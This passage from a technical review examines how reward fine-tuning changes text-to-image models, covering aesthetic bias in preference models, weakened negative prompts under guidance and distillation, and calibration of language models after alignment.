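All six preference models did worse than the two plain matchers, and within the HPS series each newer version did worse than the one before. The matchers' success shows that the prompts were not too complicated to understand, but it is less impressive than it looks because the correct answers were so lopsided. The published accuracy and F1 score for CLIP-L together imply that the anti-aesthetic picture was the right answer in at least nine pairs out of ten, so a model that always chose the odder picture would also have scored above 90%. HPSv3 still did poorly, since it chose the conventional picture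 in most pairs.

Real photographs gave an even larger gap. Guo and colleagues searched AVA, a collection from photography sites, for pictures with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure and similar traits, and kept 2,928. For each photograph, they had a model write one caption that included the style and one that left it out, then generated a clean picture from the second caption. HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the clean picture against the caption that included the style. The clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher when the style was degraded film. Some of that gap may arise because HPSv3 gives generated images higher scores than real ones, whatever their style. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would have placed them tenth of twelve on its leaderboard of image generators, and Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23.

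As derived earlier, tuning makes a model ignore a request when the default picture's extra appeal outweighs the requested picture's better match. These results match that condition. For the photographs, HPSv3 scores the clean picture almost six points higher on average than the requested one. If a developer trained a generator on HPSv3 at $\beta = 1$, a gap of 5.9 would multiply the odds of the clean picture by about 365.

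None of the tested generators is known to have trained on HPSv3, but two trained on other rewards in the table. HPSv2.1, one of DanceFlux's two rewards, chose the requested picture only 57% of the time, and DanceFlux lost most of its ability to follow such requests. PickScore chose it 85% of the time, and the SD3.5M version tuned on it still followed such requests about as often as the original model. This pattern is consistent with the reward deciding the outcome, but there are only two cases, and they differ in starting model and amount of training.

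The emotion results are harder to explain this way. Guo and colleagues used Nano Banana to generate happy faces and edit them to look angry, frightened or sad, then tested whether reward models ranked the edited face higher when the prompt described the negative emotion. HPSv3 did so for only 19% of the angry faces, 32% of the frightened ones and 44% of the sad ones, but HPSv2 did so for 70%, 64% and 88%. A reward that usually ranks the angry face higher should not, by itself, train DanceFlux to draw cheerful faces for angry prompts. Carryover from training on other prompts may be part of the cause.

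The comparison also confounds emotion with editing, because the happy face was always the original and the negative faces were always edits. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) audited a scorer that seemed to favor darker skin on synthetic faces. On 210 real faces that preference vanished, but the scorer still penalized changes to the original pixels in either direction. If HPSv3 has a similar penalty, part of its apparent penalty for anger is a penalty for editing.

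### Each reward has its own favorite look

Most preference models reward attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first looked for this bias in people. They asked 47 participants to rank faces described as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Comparing only the real photographs removes most differences in image quality, and participants still tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. They did so whether the instructions asked about quality or aesthetic preference, but the effect was larger for aesthetic preference.

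They then edited 100 faces along 40 attributes, such as age, hair color and face shape, and scored the 16,000 results. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, at 0.49 to 0.68. For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30. ImageReward's annotators were told to judge text match, fidelity and harmlessness rather than personal taste, which may be why its bias is weaker. A penalty on edited images can't easily explain these correlations, because the edits moved the attributes in both directions from the original.

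Mannering and colleagues also report that generation guided by preference models can override an explicit prompt for an unattractive face. Their correlations between model scores and attractiveness would not establish this alone, because every face had the same neutral caption and the scores could reflect only general appeal. A reward model can respond strongly to beauty and still take sufficient account of the prompt. PickScore's scores, for example, correlate closely with attractiveness (0.64), yet it was the best preference model at recognizing anti-aesthetic pictures in Guo and colleagues' test.

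Other rewards change pictures in other ways. In *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), training on HPSv2 made pictures oversaturated, while training on the UnifiedReward model made them unnaturally dark. The scores kept rising as the pictures got worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used rewards each introduce their own bias and that all of them overlook structural errors. When rewards are combined, the style can also drift during a single run. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes late checkpoints that drew most prompts as simple cartoons.

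*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that optimizing pictures for reward models also disproportionately sexualized female subjects, reinforced gender and racial stereotypes, and reduced demographic diversity. Guo and colleagues attribute demographic bias mainly to pretraining data and aesthetic bias to preference training, but these findings suggest that optimizing for reward models may contribute to demographic bias too.

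### Does the reward matter more than the tuning?

Researchers used Flow-GRPO to tune one version of SD3.5M on PickScore and another on GenEval, which rewards correct counts, colors and positions. The GenEval version stayed close to the original on every measure in the anti-aesthetic test, and its pictures showed slightly more of the requested traits in absolute terms. The PickScore version's pictures stayed much prettier. This is the best available comparison of two rewards because the starting model and general method were the same, although training may not have moved the two versions equally far from the original.

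PrefFlux is an example of preference tuning that did little harm. It complied slightly less than Flux Dev with anti-aesthetic prompts and about equally well with prompts for anger and sadness. Guo and colleagues credit these fairly normal results to training on UniGenBench, a test of complex prompt-following. But Wang and colleagues, who developed the method, say they trained the model with a reward based on preferences and used UniGenBench to evaluate it. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images, a preference model compares every pair, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The harm may have been small because the pairwise model responds more to the prompt, or because win rates don't exaggerate tiny differences in score the way normalized scores do.

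Flux Krea had the best anti-aesthetic results in its family even though its developers also used preference optimization. But Flux Krea began from a raw checkpoint, whereas Flux Dev had probably already lost some flexibility before anyone made DanceFlux from it. Guo and colleagues did not test that raw checkpoint, so Flux Krea may have become much less steerable than the checkpoint and still done better than Flux Dev.

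A model can produce attractive images by default and still be easy to steer, as Nano Banana does. Its ordinary images scored about the same on HPSv3 as Flux Dev's, but its score fell by 9.4 points on prompts for unattractive images, compared with 3.2 for Flux Dev. Google keeps the model closed, so we can't tell which kind of training produces this combination. Nano Banana may simply follow all prompts more closely because it is a larger or better model.

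### Few tests cover named or rare art styles

Guo and colleagues test models with prompts for qualities that a preference dataset's guidelines describe as faults, usually several at once, so the requests conflict with general taste by design. This makes the test good at finding failures, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. An artist would also write a different kind of prompt. Someone who wants a Fauvist landscape or a Dada collage names a tradition with many examples in the pretraining data, rather than listing "muddy colors" and "chaotic composition" as separate demands. The model might follow the named style more easily, or it might produce a prettified version that an automatic judge would accept.

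UniGenBench's 600 prompts include a style category, and Wang and colleagues found that strong open and closed models already do well on it. The models struggled mainly with logical reasoning and complicated grammar. This is evidence against a broad loss of style control in modern tuned generators. But a high score on a general style category can hide failures on rare styles, and comparing finished models doesn't show what tuning changed.

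Few published tests address the question directly. A direct test would need a list of named styles from common to obscure, repeated samples from the same model before and after tuning, and judges who know the styles well. The claim that reward fine-tuning erases rare art styles is a reasonable extrapolation from results on blur, gloom and anger, but nobody has properly measured it.

### The case for an opinionated model

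Krea, a company that makes image tools, built Flux Krea to avoid what users call the "AI look" of waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and excessive shine. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes the company's account, which blames part of the look on the automatic scores that developers share. Krea found that LAION Aesthetics, a model that many developers use to select training images, was strongly biased toward women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. This kind of bias enters before any preference optimization, so a finished model's glossy default does not prove that preference optimization caused it.

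Krea's main objection is to averaging tastes. It considers large and varied preference data helpful where there is a right answer, as with spelling or anatomy, but argues that mixing tastes is counterproductive for aesthetics. If one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a model could learn to please either one, but training it on data from both produces a compromise that satisfies neither.

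Tuning on the combined preferences of users with different tastes can make an image model produce mostly a style that is nobody's favorite. Suppose that three equally large groups of users each have a different favorite among fashion photographs, minimalist drawings and watercolors. Everyone's second choice is a glossy stock-photo look, and each group likes the remaining two styles equally. Two of the three groups would then choose a glossy picture over one in any other style. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these choices scores the glossy look $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ above each of the others. If the base model produced all four looks equally often, tuning at $\beta = 0.1$ would make 99.7% of its pictures glossy.

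To avoid this, Krea chose a taste deliberately. According to LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a summary of the company's account, the team wanted a starting model that earlier tuning had not shaped, and got flux-dev-raw from Black Forest Labs, the developer of Flux. They first used supervised fine-tuning on hand-picked pictures and some output from their earlier model. They then ran several rounds of preference optimization on comparisons by annotators who knew the model's weaknesses well and worked toward a clear artistic direction. The whole process used fewer than a million examples. Krea found that overfitting to a particular style often worked better than trying to suit everyone. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the release announcement, calls the model "opinionated".

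An opinionated model still has a narrow default, and users with other tastes have to steer it or choose another model. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that users can steer Flux Krea fairly well, which fits the earlier point that a model with a narrow default can still be steerable. Krea doesn't report testing this, and its evidence for the benefits of one taste over many is mainly its own experience of building the model.

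Krea later put more weight on stylistic range. In the *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues write that many image systems have converged on a narrow set of default looks, which makes them less useful for exploring ideas. They used aesthetic scores in pretraining only to discard extremely poor images, since such scores can wrongly penalize deliberate motion blur. But the final stages of training still push toward attractive pictures. Krea says that supervised fine-tuning uses a small set of highly aesthetic images, and that a general aesthetic reward is the main driver of the reinforcement learning, alongside separate rewards for following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding malformed structure. The anti-aesthetic test could show whether this mixture preserves unusual styles better than a single preference score does.

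### Should one aesthetic serve everyone?

Guo and colleagues object to a universal aesthetic on principle as well as on the evidence. They accept that a population has an average taste, but only as a statistic. They argue that a model tuned to that average is built for an imaginary person, and that overriding an explicit request puts that person's taste above the actual user's. They point to movements such as Expressionism and Dada, whose artists used ugliness on purpose and were at first rejected by many people. They also worry that a steady supply of cheerful images suggests that sadness, fear and anger are defects, and that using a single score replaces a rich and disputed value with something easy to optimize.

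The way developers collect preferences can remove minority tastes before training starts. Guo and colleagues note that about 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This filtering makes the labels more consistent, but it discards the pairs people disagree on, which are likely to include unconventional pictures.

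Guo and colleagues don't oppose a pleasing default. They say that a system may reasonably follow general taste until the user asks for something else. One argument for such a default is that most people who type a short prompt want a good-looking picture, so it saves them work. Another is that users complain about many of the traits in the anti-aesthetic prompts when they appear uninvited. Guo and colleagues answer that, of their dimensions, only lack of clarity could pass for a technical fault, and that photographers use even blur deliberately.

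This leaves less disagreement than the phrase "aesthetic authoritarianism" in the paper's conclusion suggests. People who defend a pleasing default assume that users who want something different can ask for it. That assumption can fail, as it does with DanceFlux, but Nano Banana can produce unusual styles on request. The remaining dispute is whether developers can keep those styles available without making ordinary pictures worse, and the evidence on that is thin because the model that does both best is closed.

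Guo and colleagues don't directly test some of their broader claims. They suggest that users will gradually adopt the model's taste, a process they call reversed alignment, and that polished pictures will then shape the preference data for later models. This is possible, but they didn't study users over time. They also suggest that developers may be protecting their reputations rather than serving users. The experiments can't establish developers' motives, since a team that trains on a popular aesthetic score because everyone else does would get the same results.

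A developer can also supply a pleasing default without changing the generator. *POET* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to rewrite short prompts into detailed ones and left the image model untouched. When the rewriter was optimized for aesthetics, the resulting pictures were rated more attractive than those from the original prompts in about 82% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Human annotators also preferred pictures from rewritten prompts. If users can switch the rewriter off, they keep the generator's full range. However, Krea found that the rewriter it trained for Krea 2 could itself settle on a single safe, high-scoring house style unless it was also rewarded for variety throughout training.

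## Do negative prompts stop working?

Reward fine-tuning may weaken negative prompts, but no published experiment appears to have tested this directly. The concern is that a negative prompt works only if the model can still represent the thing to avoid, and tuning can make a model worse at producing things people dislike. Negative prompts have no effect in many fast image models, but the main cause is distillation, a separate kind of training that lets a model finish a picture in fewer steps.

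### Two ways to leave something out

Someone who wants a bike without wheels can write "a bike with no wheels" in the prompt. This negation inside the prompt works only if the model correctly applies "no" to the rest of the phrase. Alternatively, they can write "a bike" in the prompt and "wheels" in a separate box for the negative prompt. The sampler then does the subtraction, so the model doesn't have to process a "no".

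Image models often handle negation inside the prompt badly. Guo and Du (2025) note in *VSF* that asking for a scientist who is not wearing glasses sometimes produces glasses more often than asking for a scientist. Part of the problem is the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the image model. In one version of CLIP, they found that "a dog running" was closer to "a dog not running" (a similarity of 0.92) than to "a dog" (0.87). Newer generators still have this problem. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), negating a single statement cut the accuracy of FLUX.2 [dev] from 76.3% to 42.6%.

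Guo and Du also tried both methods on Qwen-Image, with difficult requests to leave out an essential part of an object. The model left the part out 19% of the time with a negative prompt and 10% of the time with negation inside the prompt. GPT-4o, which has no separate negative prompt, succeeded 70.5% of the time with negation inside the prompt. Training could make a model better at following one kind of instruction and worse at following the other, so the two should be tested separately.

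### How guidance uses a negative prompt

Negative prompts come from classifier-free guidance (CFG). In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Ho and Salimans trained one network to remove noise with a prompt and without one. At each step, the sampler runs the network once with the prompt and once with a blank prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which makes the picture fit the prompt more closely. Users later found they could replace the blank prompt with a description of what they didn't want.

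To derive the formula, let $c$ be the prompt and $n$ the negative prompt. Guidance favors pictures that are likely given $c$ and much less likely given $n$, so it aims for probabilities proportional to

$$p(x \mid c)\left[\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid n)}\right]^{\omega},$$

where $\omega$ sets the strength. Taking logarithms gives

$$(\omega+1)\log p(x \mid c) - \omega \log p(x \mid n).$$

The network's noise prediction $\epsilon$ is proportional to the slope of the log-probability with its sign reversed, and the factor is the same for both prompts. The predictions therefore combine in the same way:

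$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = (\omega+1)\,\epsilon(c) - \omega\,\epsilon(n) = \epsilon(c) + \omega\big[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(n)\big].$$

Guidance thus starts from the prediction for the prompt and adds $\omega$ times the gap between the two predictions. If there is no gap, the negative prompt does nothing, however large $\omega$ is. (Many programs ask for a "guidance scale" instead, which equals $\omega + 1$, so a scale of 1 switches guidance off.)

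To see how tuning could shrink the gap, suppose each prediction is a single number on a sharpness scale, the negative prompt is "blurry", and $\omega = 4$.

| Model (invented numbers) | Prediction for the prompt | Prediction for "blurry" | Guided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | −4 | 16 |
| Tuned model | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Tuned model, if both predictions had risen equally | 1 | −3 | 17 |
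| Tuned model, with the base model's prediction for "blurry" | 1 | −4 | 21 |

The tuned model's own prediction is sharper, but its guided result is less sharp, because its prediction for "blurry" is no longer very blurry. To get back to 16, the user would have to raise $\omega$ to 15, which would also exaggerate every other difference between the two predictions.

The third row shows that negative prompts become weaker only if tuning changes the prediction for "blurry" more than the prediction for the ordinary prompt. The carryover described earlier could cause this larger change, particularly if ordinary pictures were already fairly sharp.

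The anti-aesthetic tests by Guo, Qian and colleagues give some indirect support to the idea that negative prompts weaken after reward tuning. DanceFlux often failed to produce blur or gloom on request. The sampler passes a negative prompt through the same network as an ordinary prompt, then steers the image away from the result. If the model no longer draws blur when asked, a negative prompt for blur should have little effect. A negative prompt that names an object, such as "umbrella", should survive tuning better, because a preference reward does not generally penalize umbrellas.

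### Putting dislikes back into the negative branch

*Diffusion-NPO* (Wang, Shui and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that preference training teaches a model what people like but neglects the negative branch, the prediction that guidance pushes away from. That branch should represent what people dislike, but the usual methods use the same tuned weights for both branches.

Their first experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 after DPO. They kept the tuned weights for the prompt and used a mixture of 60% tuned and 40% original weights for the negative branch. The mixture scored clearly better on four automatic preference scores than the tuned model used for both branches with the same starting noise. If the predictions in the invented example mixed in the same proportions, the prediction for "blurry" would fall from 0 to −1.6 and the guided result would rise from 5 to 11.4.

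They then trained the negative branch directly, using a method they call negative preference optimization (NPO), which needs no new data. With preference pairs, they swap the preferred and rejected pictures, and with a reward model, they replace each reward $R$ with $1 - R$. The resulting model tends to produce what people dislike, and the sampler uses it only for the negative branch.

Wang and colleagues found they usually had to keep part of the ordinary preference tuning in the negative branch as well. If the two predictions have too little in common, subtracting one from the other mostly amplifies noise. For two independent predictions, each with a variance of 1, the guided result has a variance of $(\omega+1)^2 + \omega^2$, which is 41 at $\omega = 4$.

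The table shows average scores before and after they added NPO. SPO is a relative of DPO that scores fresh pictures during training.

| Starting model | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | LAION Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 20.75 → 21.26 | 26.84 → 27.36 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 5.54 → 5.67 |
| SD 1.5 after DPO | 20.98 → 21.58 | 25.05 → 27.60 | 0.11 → 0.31 | 5.51 → 5.76 |
| SD 1.5 after SPO | 21.41 → 21.65 | 26.85 → 27.09 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 5.95 → 6.00 |
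| SDXL | 22.06 → 22.32 | 27.89 → 28.11 | 0.62 → 0.68 | 6.11 → 6.14 |
| SDXL after DPO | 22.57 → 22.69 | 28.58 → 28.78 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 6.10 → 6.11 |
| SDXL after SPO | 22.97 → 23.08 | 28.58 → 28.70 | 1.03 → 1.05 | 6.35 → 6.44 |

Adding NPO raised every score, and longer DPO training did not match its effect. A model with ten times the usual DPO training reached 21.05 on PickScore, while one with the usual amount plus NPO reached 21.47. Volunteers in a 15-person study also preferred the detail, color and lighting of the NPO pictures.

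But these results don't show that preference tuning damaged the negative branch. If it had, NPO should have helped tuned models more than untuned ones. On SDXL, the original model gained more than either tuned version on PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, though the tuned versions may have had less room to improve. On SD 1.5, the DPO model gained the most, but its starting HPSv2 score of 25.05 looks unusually low. Wang and colleagues also trained their own DPO models to compare training lengths, and the one with the usual amount of training scored 27.17 without NPO and 27.46 with it.

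The mixing experiment's results have another possible explanation. When the negative branch has less preference tuning than the positive one, the difference between them includes part of what DPO changed, and guidance amplifies the whole difference. Preference scores could therefore rise even if the tuned model's own negative branch worked well.

Wang and colleagues measured how much people would like the pictures, not whether the thing named in a negative prompt was absent. A model can make pictures people like more without getting better at leaving things out. NPO might make some requests harder to satisfy, such as those for grim or blurry pictures, because it pushes every picture away from what people generally dislike.

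*Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025) gives broader evidence that fine-tuning can harm this branch. When developers fine-tune a generator to accept a new kind of input, its predictions without that input often get worse. Replacing them with the original model's predictions improved the results considerably, and even predictions from a different pretrained model helped. None of these experiments used a preference reward, so they support the mechanism but don't show that reward fine-tuning triggers it.

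### Learning the negative input

A developer can also leave the generator unchanged and optimize the negative input. Users often write negative prompts such as "low resolution, distorted" to improve their pictures in general. *ReNeg* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces such a prompt with a learned embedding, a set of numbers in the format the text encoder produces. The method starts from the embedding of a blank prompt, generates pictures with guidance, scores them with HPSv2.1, and adjusts only the embedding to raise the score.

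On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average HPSv2.1 score over four styles was 25.2 with no negative prompt, 26.8 with a handwritten one and 31.1 with the learned embedding. Diffusion-DPO, which changes the entire generator, reached 26.7, about the same as the handwritten prompt. The learned embedding's lead is large partly because it was trained and tested on the same score. On PickScore, which was not used in training, it beat Diffusion-DPO by only 19.90 to 19.48.

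Li and colleagues did not report how a handwritten negative prompt affects the DPO-tuned model. The handwritten list added about 1.5 points to the original model. A smaller gain on the tuned model would suggest that tuning weakens negative prompts, or at least that it had already fixed the faults the list was meant to prevent.

ReNeg leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so users can remove the embedding and get the original model back. While in use, however, the embedding replaces the negative prompt, where a user would normally name something to exclude. When Li and colleagues used the embedding as an ordinary prompt, it produced muted pictures with no clear subject, so it seems to capture general unattractiveness rather than anything a user could name. They also note that the best negative input depends on the request, with "cartoonish" useful when the user wants a photograph and "realism"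 when the user wants a cartoon. They therefore offer a version that adjusts the embedding for each prompt, which raised the scores slightly further.

### When guidance is switched off

Reward fine-tuning can also affect negative prompts indirectly by making guidance seem unnecessary. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* compares reinforcement learning runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without guidance and at guidance scales of 2 and 4.5. Before tuning, guidance greatly improved how well pictures matched their prompts. The difference narrowed during training, and the paper calls the value of guidance after tuning "debatable", since it requires extra computation and reduces diversity.

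If a developer drops guidance for these reasons, the sampler no longer makes a negative prediction, so users can no longer use negative prompts, even though the pictures look better. The narrowing gap doesn't show that negative prompts themselves had weakened, because each run trained with its own guidance setting and the unguided model may have learned to do without guidance. The paper also measured general quality rather than how well negative prompts keep things out of the picture.

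#### Z-Image and its Turbo version

Z-Image, an open generator from Alibaba, seems at first to offer a real before-and-after comparison. The model card, Tongyi-MAI's *Z-Image*, compares two versions.

| | Z-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling steps | 28 to 50 | 8 |
| Uses guidance | yes | no |
| Negative prompts | yes | no |
| Reinforcement learning | no | yes |
| Diversity | high | low |
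| Visual quality | high | very high |

Reinforcement learning may not explain why Turbo lost both negative prompts and variety, because the model was also distilled. According to the technical report, *Z-Image* (2025), the developers started with SFT, then distilled the model to eight steps with some reinforcement learning mixed in. They then used DPO on checkable qualities such as correct spelling and object counts, and finally more reinforcement learning for realism, attractiveness and instruction-following. They published no version with only distillation or only reward fine-tuning.

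The developers' explanation suggests that negative prompts stop working because of distillation. A reply in Tongyi-MAI's *PROMPTING GUIDE*, a discussion thread about Turbo, says that a few-step distilled model of this kind runs without guidance and so doesn't use negative prompts, even if the user writes one.

The loss of diversity is harder to explain. On a standard test, Turbo's diversity score was 28% lower than Z-Image's with English prompts (0.139 versus 0.194) and 45% lower with Chinese prompts (0.134 versus 0.243). Distillation could cause this, because it trains the model to turn noise into a picture along a much more predictable path. Reinforcement learning could too, since all three rewards in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 experiments reduced diversity without any distillation.

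Z-Image itself isn't a base model either, because it has already had SFT. Its developers say they used SFT to narrow outputs toward high-quality pictures, though they also gave more weight to rare subjects and art styles to avoid losing them. Hugging Face's *Z Image Turbo* has an earlier comparison that includes a version with only pretraining, and it lists diversity as high for that version, medium for Z-Image and low for Turbo. These are the developers' labels rather than measurements, but they suggest that some variety was lost before either distillation or reinforcement learning began.

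### How distillation disables negative prompts, and a way to restore them

Distillation trains a fast student model to match a slow teacher. Z-Image's teacher needs about 100 network evaluations to make a good picture with guidance, while its student, Turbo, needs eight. The student learns to produce in one pass what the teacher produces by combining two predictions, so the effect of guidance becomes part of the student's weights. If the teacher's guidance always used a blank negative prompt, the student never learned how a different one should change the picture, and this can happen even without a preference reward.

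Turning guidance back on doesn't help. Guo and Du tried it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, with four steps, a prompt for a Canadian winter landscape and the negative prompt "lake". The lake stayed and the trees became badly oversaturated. Earlier work they cite suggests why. In an ordinary sampler, a negative prompt acts with a delay, canceling the unwanted thing after it has begun to appear. With very few steps, the predictions for the two prompts can lead to different pictures, and combining them gives an unnatural blend instead of removing anything.

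Guo and Du's method, Value Sign Flip (VSF), works inside the network instead. In an attention layer, each region of the picture compares itself with the words of the prompt and takes in information from those that match. VSF adds the words of the negative prompt and reverses the sign of the information they supply, while leaving the matching itself unchanged. In its simplest form, a region receives

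$$Z = W Z^{+} - \alpha (1-W) Z^{-},$$

where $Z^{+}$ is the information from the prompt, $Z^{-}$ is the information from the negative prompt, $W$ is the share of the region's attention that goes to the prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Where the picture starts to look like an umbrella, more attention goes to "umbrella", $W$ falls, and the subtraction gets stronger. Other regions are mostly unaffected. Models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 process text and image together, so VSF also has to block the reversed signal from reaching the prompt.

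The test of VSF used 200 pairs of prompts in which the negative prompt usually names an essential part of the object, such as a bike's wheels. Each method made two pictures per pair, and a Llama model judged them. NAG and NASA are earlier methods that also work in the attention layers but subtract by a fixed amount.

| Method | Followed the prompt | Left out the unwanted item | Quality (0 to 1) |
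|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model, no negative prompt | 99% | 19.5% | 0.968 |
| Fast model, NAG tuned for exclusion | 97.5% | 32% | 0.901 |
| Fast model, NASA | 97% | 38% | 0.867 |
| Fast model, VSF set for quality | 98% | 42% | 0.986 |
| Fast model, VSF set for exclusion | 87% | 54.5% | 0.952 |
| 28-step model, ordinary guidance | 100% | 30% | 0.956 |

The first row is above zero because some prompts hint at the absence with words like "empty", and because a model sometimes leaves things out by chance. Ordinary guidance scored only about ten points higher, so negative prompts can be weak on hard requests, whatever their effect on easier ones. VSF did better even in a fast model, although the model followed the main prompt less often at VSF's strongest setting. VSF took about 3 seconds per picture, compared with 2.1 seconds for the same model without a negative prompt.

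On a sample with human labels, the automatic judge agreed with people 85% of the time about whether the item was missing. VSF was still ahead when people labeled 20 pictures per method, at 55% against 15% for NASA and 25% for the stronger version of NAG.

VSF can work only if the distilled model still represents the unwanted thing, so these results suggest that distillation removes the user's way of excluding things but not the model's representation of them. Reward fine-tuning could instead weaken that representation while leaving guidance in place. VSF might then help less because, like guidance, it relies on the model's response to the negative prompt. Guo and Du did not compare models before and after reward fine-tuning.

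### What the reward can see

A standard image reward model receives the prompt and the picture but not the negative prompt, so it can't reward a generator for leaving out what the user listed, and it may penalize the result for looking strange. In an example from Guo and Du, GPT-4o removed the keys from a picture of a piano as requested. HPSv2 scored the original picture at 0.330 and the edited one at 0.319. Adding "no keys" to the prompt raised the edited picture's score to 0.324, which was still 0.006 below the original's. That gap, equal to 0.6 on the scale used in the Diffusion-NPO table, is almost as large as the improvement that DPO brought to SDXL.

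This is a single pair of pictures, and the edit may have introduced other flaws. But if HPSv2 often ranked pictures this way, training on it would teach a generator to keep the piano's keys even when the prompt excludes them.

The closest before-and-after measurements come from UniGenBench, which tests negation inside the prompt. Its Grammar score combines negation with pronoun reference and consistency of details. When Wang, Li and colleagues tuned FLUX.1 [dev], this score fell from 60.96 to 58.02 with HPSv2 as the reward and to 59.36 with HPSv2 and CLIP together. It rose to 62.43 with UnifiedReward and to 63.27 with their pairwise method, Pref-GRPO. As with unusual styles, the choice of reward seems to matter more than tuning itself.

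*Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for four other tuned versions of the same model. Their overall scores rose from 61.59 to between 66 and 69, while their Grammar scores fell from 60.83 to between 58.8 and 60.7. The drops in Grammar are small, and because that score combines three skills, negation could have improved while another skill got worse.

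The mechanism has some support for separate negative prompts, but no one has measured how reward fine-tuning affects them. That would require generating images with one undistilled model before and after tuning, using the same starting noise, and counting how often the named thing appears with and without the negative prompt. Both counts are needed because if the tuned model rarely produces blur without the negative prompt, the prompt has very little to remove.

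## Do models become worse judges of their own certainty?

Language models usually become overconfident during post-training, at least as measured by the probabilities they assign to answers. Preference optimization contributes to this, but SFT can cause it too, and studies disagree about which contributes more. The evidence on confidence stated in words is more mixed. On multiple-choice questions, training on a few thousand labeled examples can correct much of the overconfidence.

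### Computing the calibration error

Suppose a model answers 20 questions and gives each answer one of three confidence levels.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 70% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 20 points | 6.0 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0 points | 0.0 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 13.5 points, or 0.135. In general, with $N$ answers sorted into groups $B_m$ by confidence,

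$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

No group in the table is underconfident, so the ECE equals the average confidence (78.5%) minus the overall accuracy (65%).

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence isn't useful. If the model gave all 20 answers a confidence of 65%, its ECE would be zero, but a user couldn't tell which answers to check. Many studies also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.66 for the answers in the table and would be 0.5, the same as chance, if the model gave them all 65%.

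### Where the confidence comes from

Studies disagree partly because they measure confidence in different ways. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D as the next token. This works less well for open questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer with different probabilities. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sample 50 answers, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

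Another option is to ask the model to state its certainty as a number. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) combines these approaches for open questions by asking the model whether its answer is correct, then comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

One model can do well on one measure and badly on another. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its token probabilities. Similarly, GPT-4o can describe a distribution that it doesn't reproduce in its answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that framing also affects confidence, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

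### Calibration before and after alignment

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the pretrained model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 and the post-trained model 0.074. The plots include the probabilities of all four options, and many wrong options get almost no probability, which tends to make ECE smaller. Studies that count only the model's chosen answer therefore report larger figures for similar overconfidence. OpenAI plotted results only from before and after all post-training, so the plots don't show how much of the change came from SFT and how much from RLHF.

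Finished models were also worse calibrated than their base models in other comparisons. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023), every aligned model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its pretrained version, whatever its size. Sorensen and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated on Spectrum Suite than the base versions in all 10 comparisons.

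Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with SFT and then RLHF to find which stage worsens calibration. They measured calibration on predicting ordinary text, on naming entities in Wikipedia articles, and on MMLU. SFT generally raised the ECE, and more training usually raised it further. Calibration worsened most with Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, and less with conversations written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because Alpaca's answers are too alike. RLHF after SFT on Alpaca did not make calibration significantly worse.

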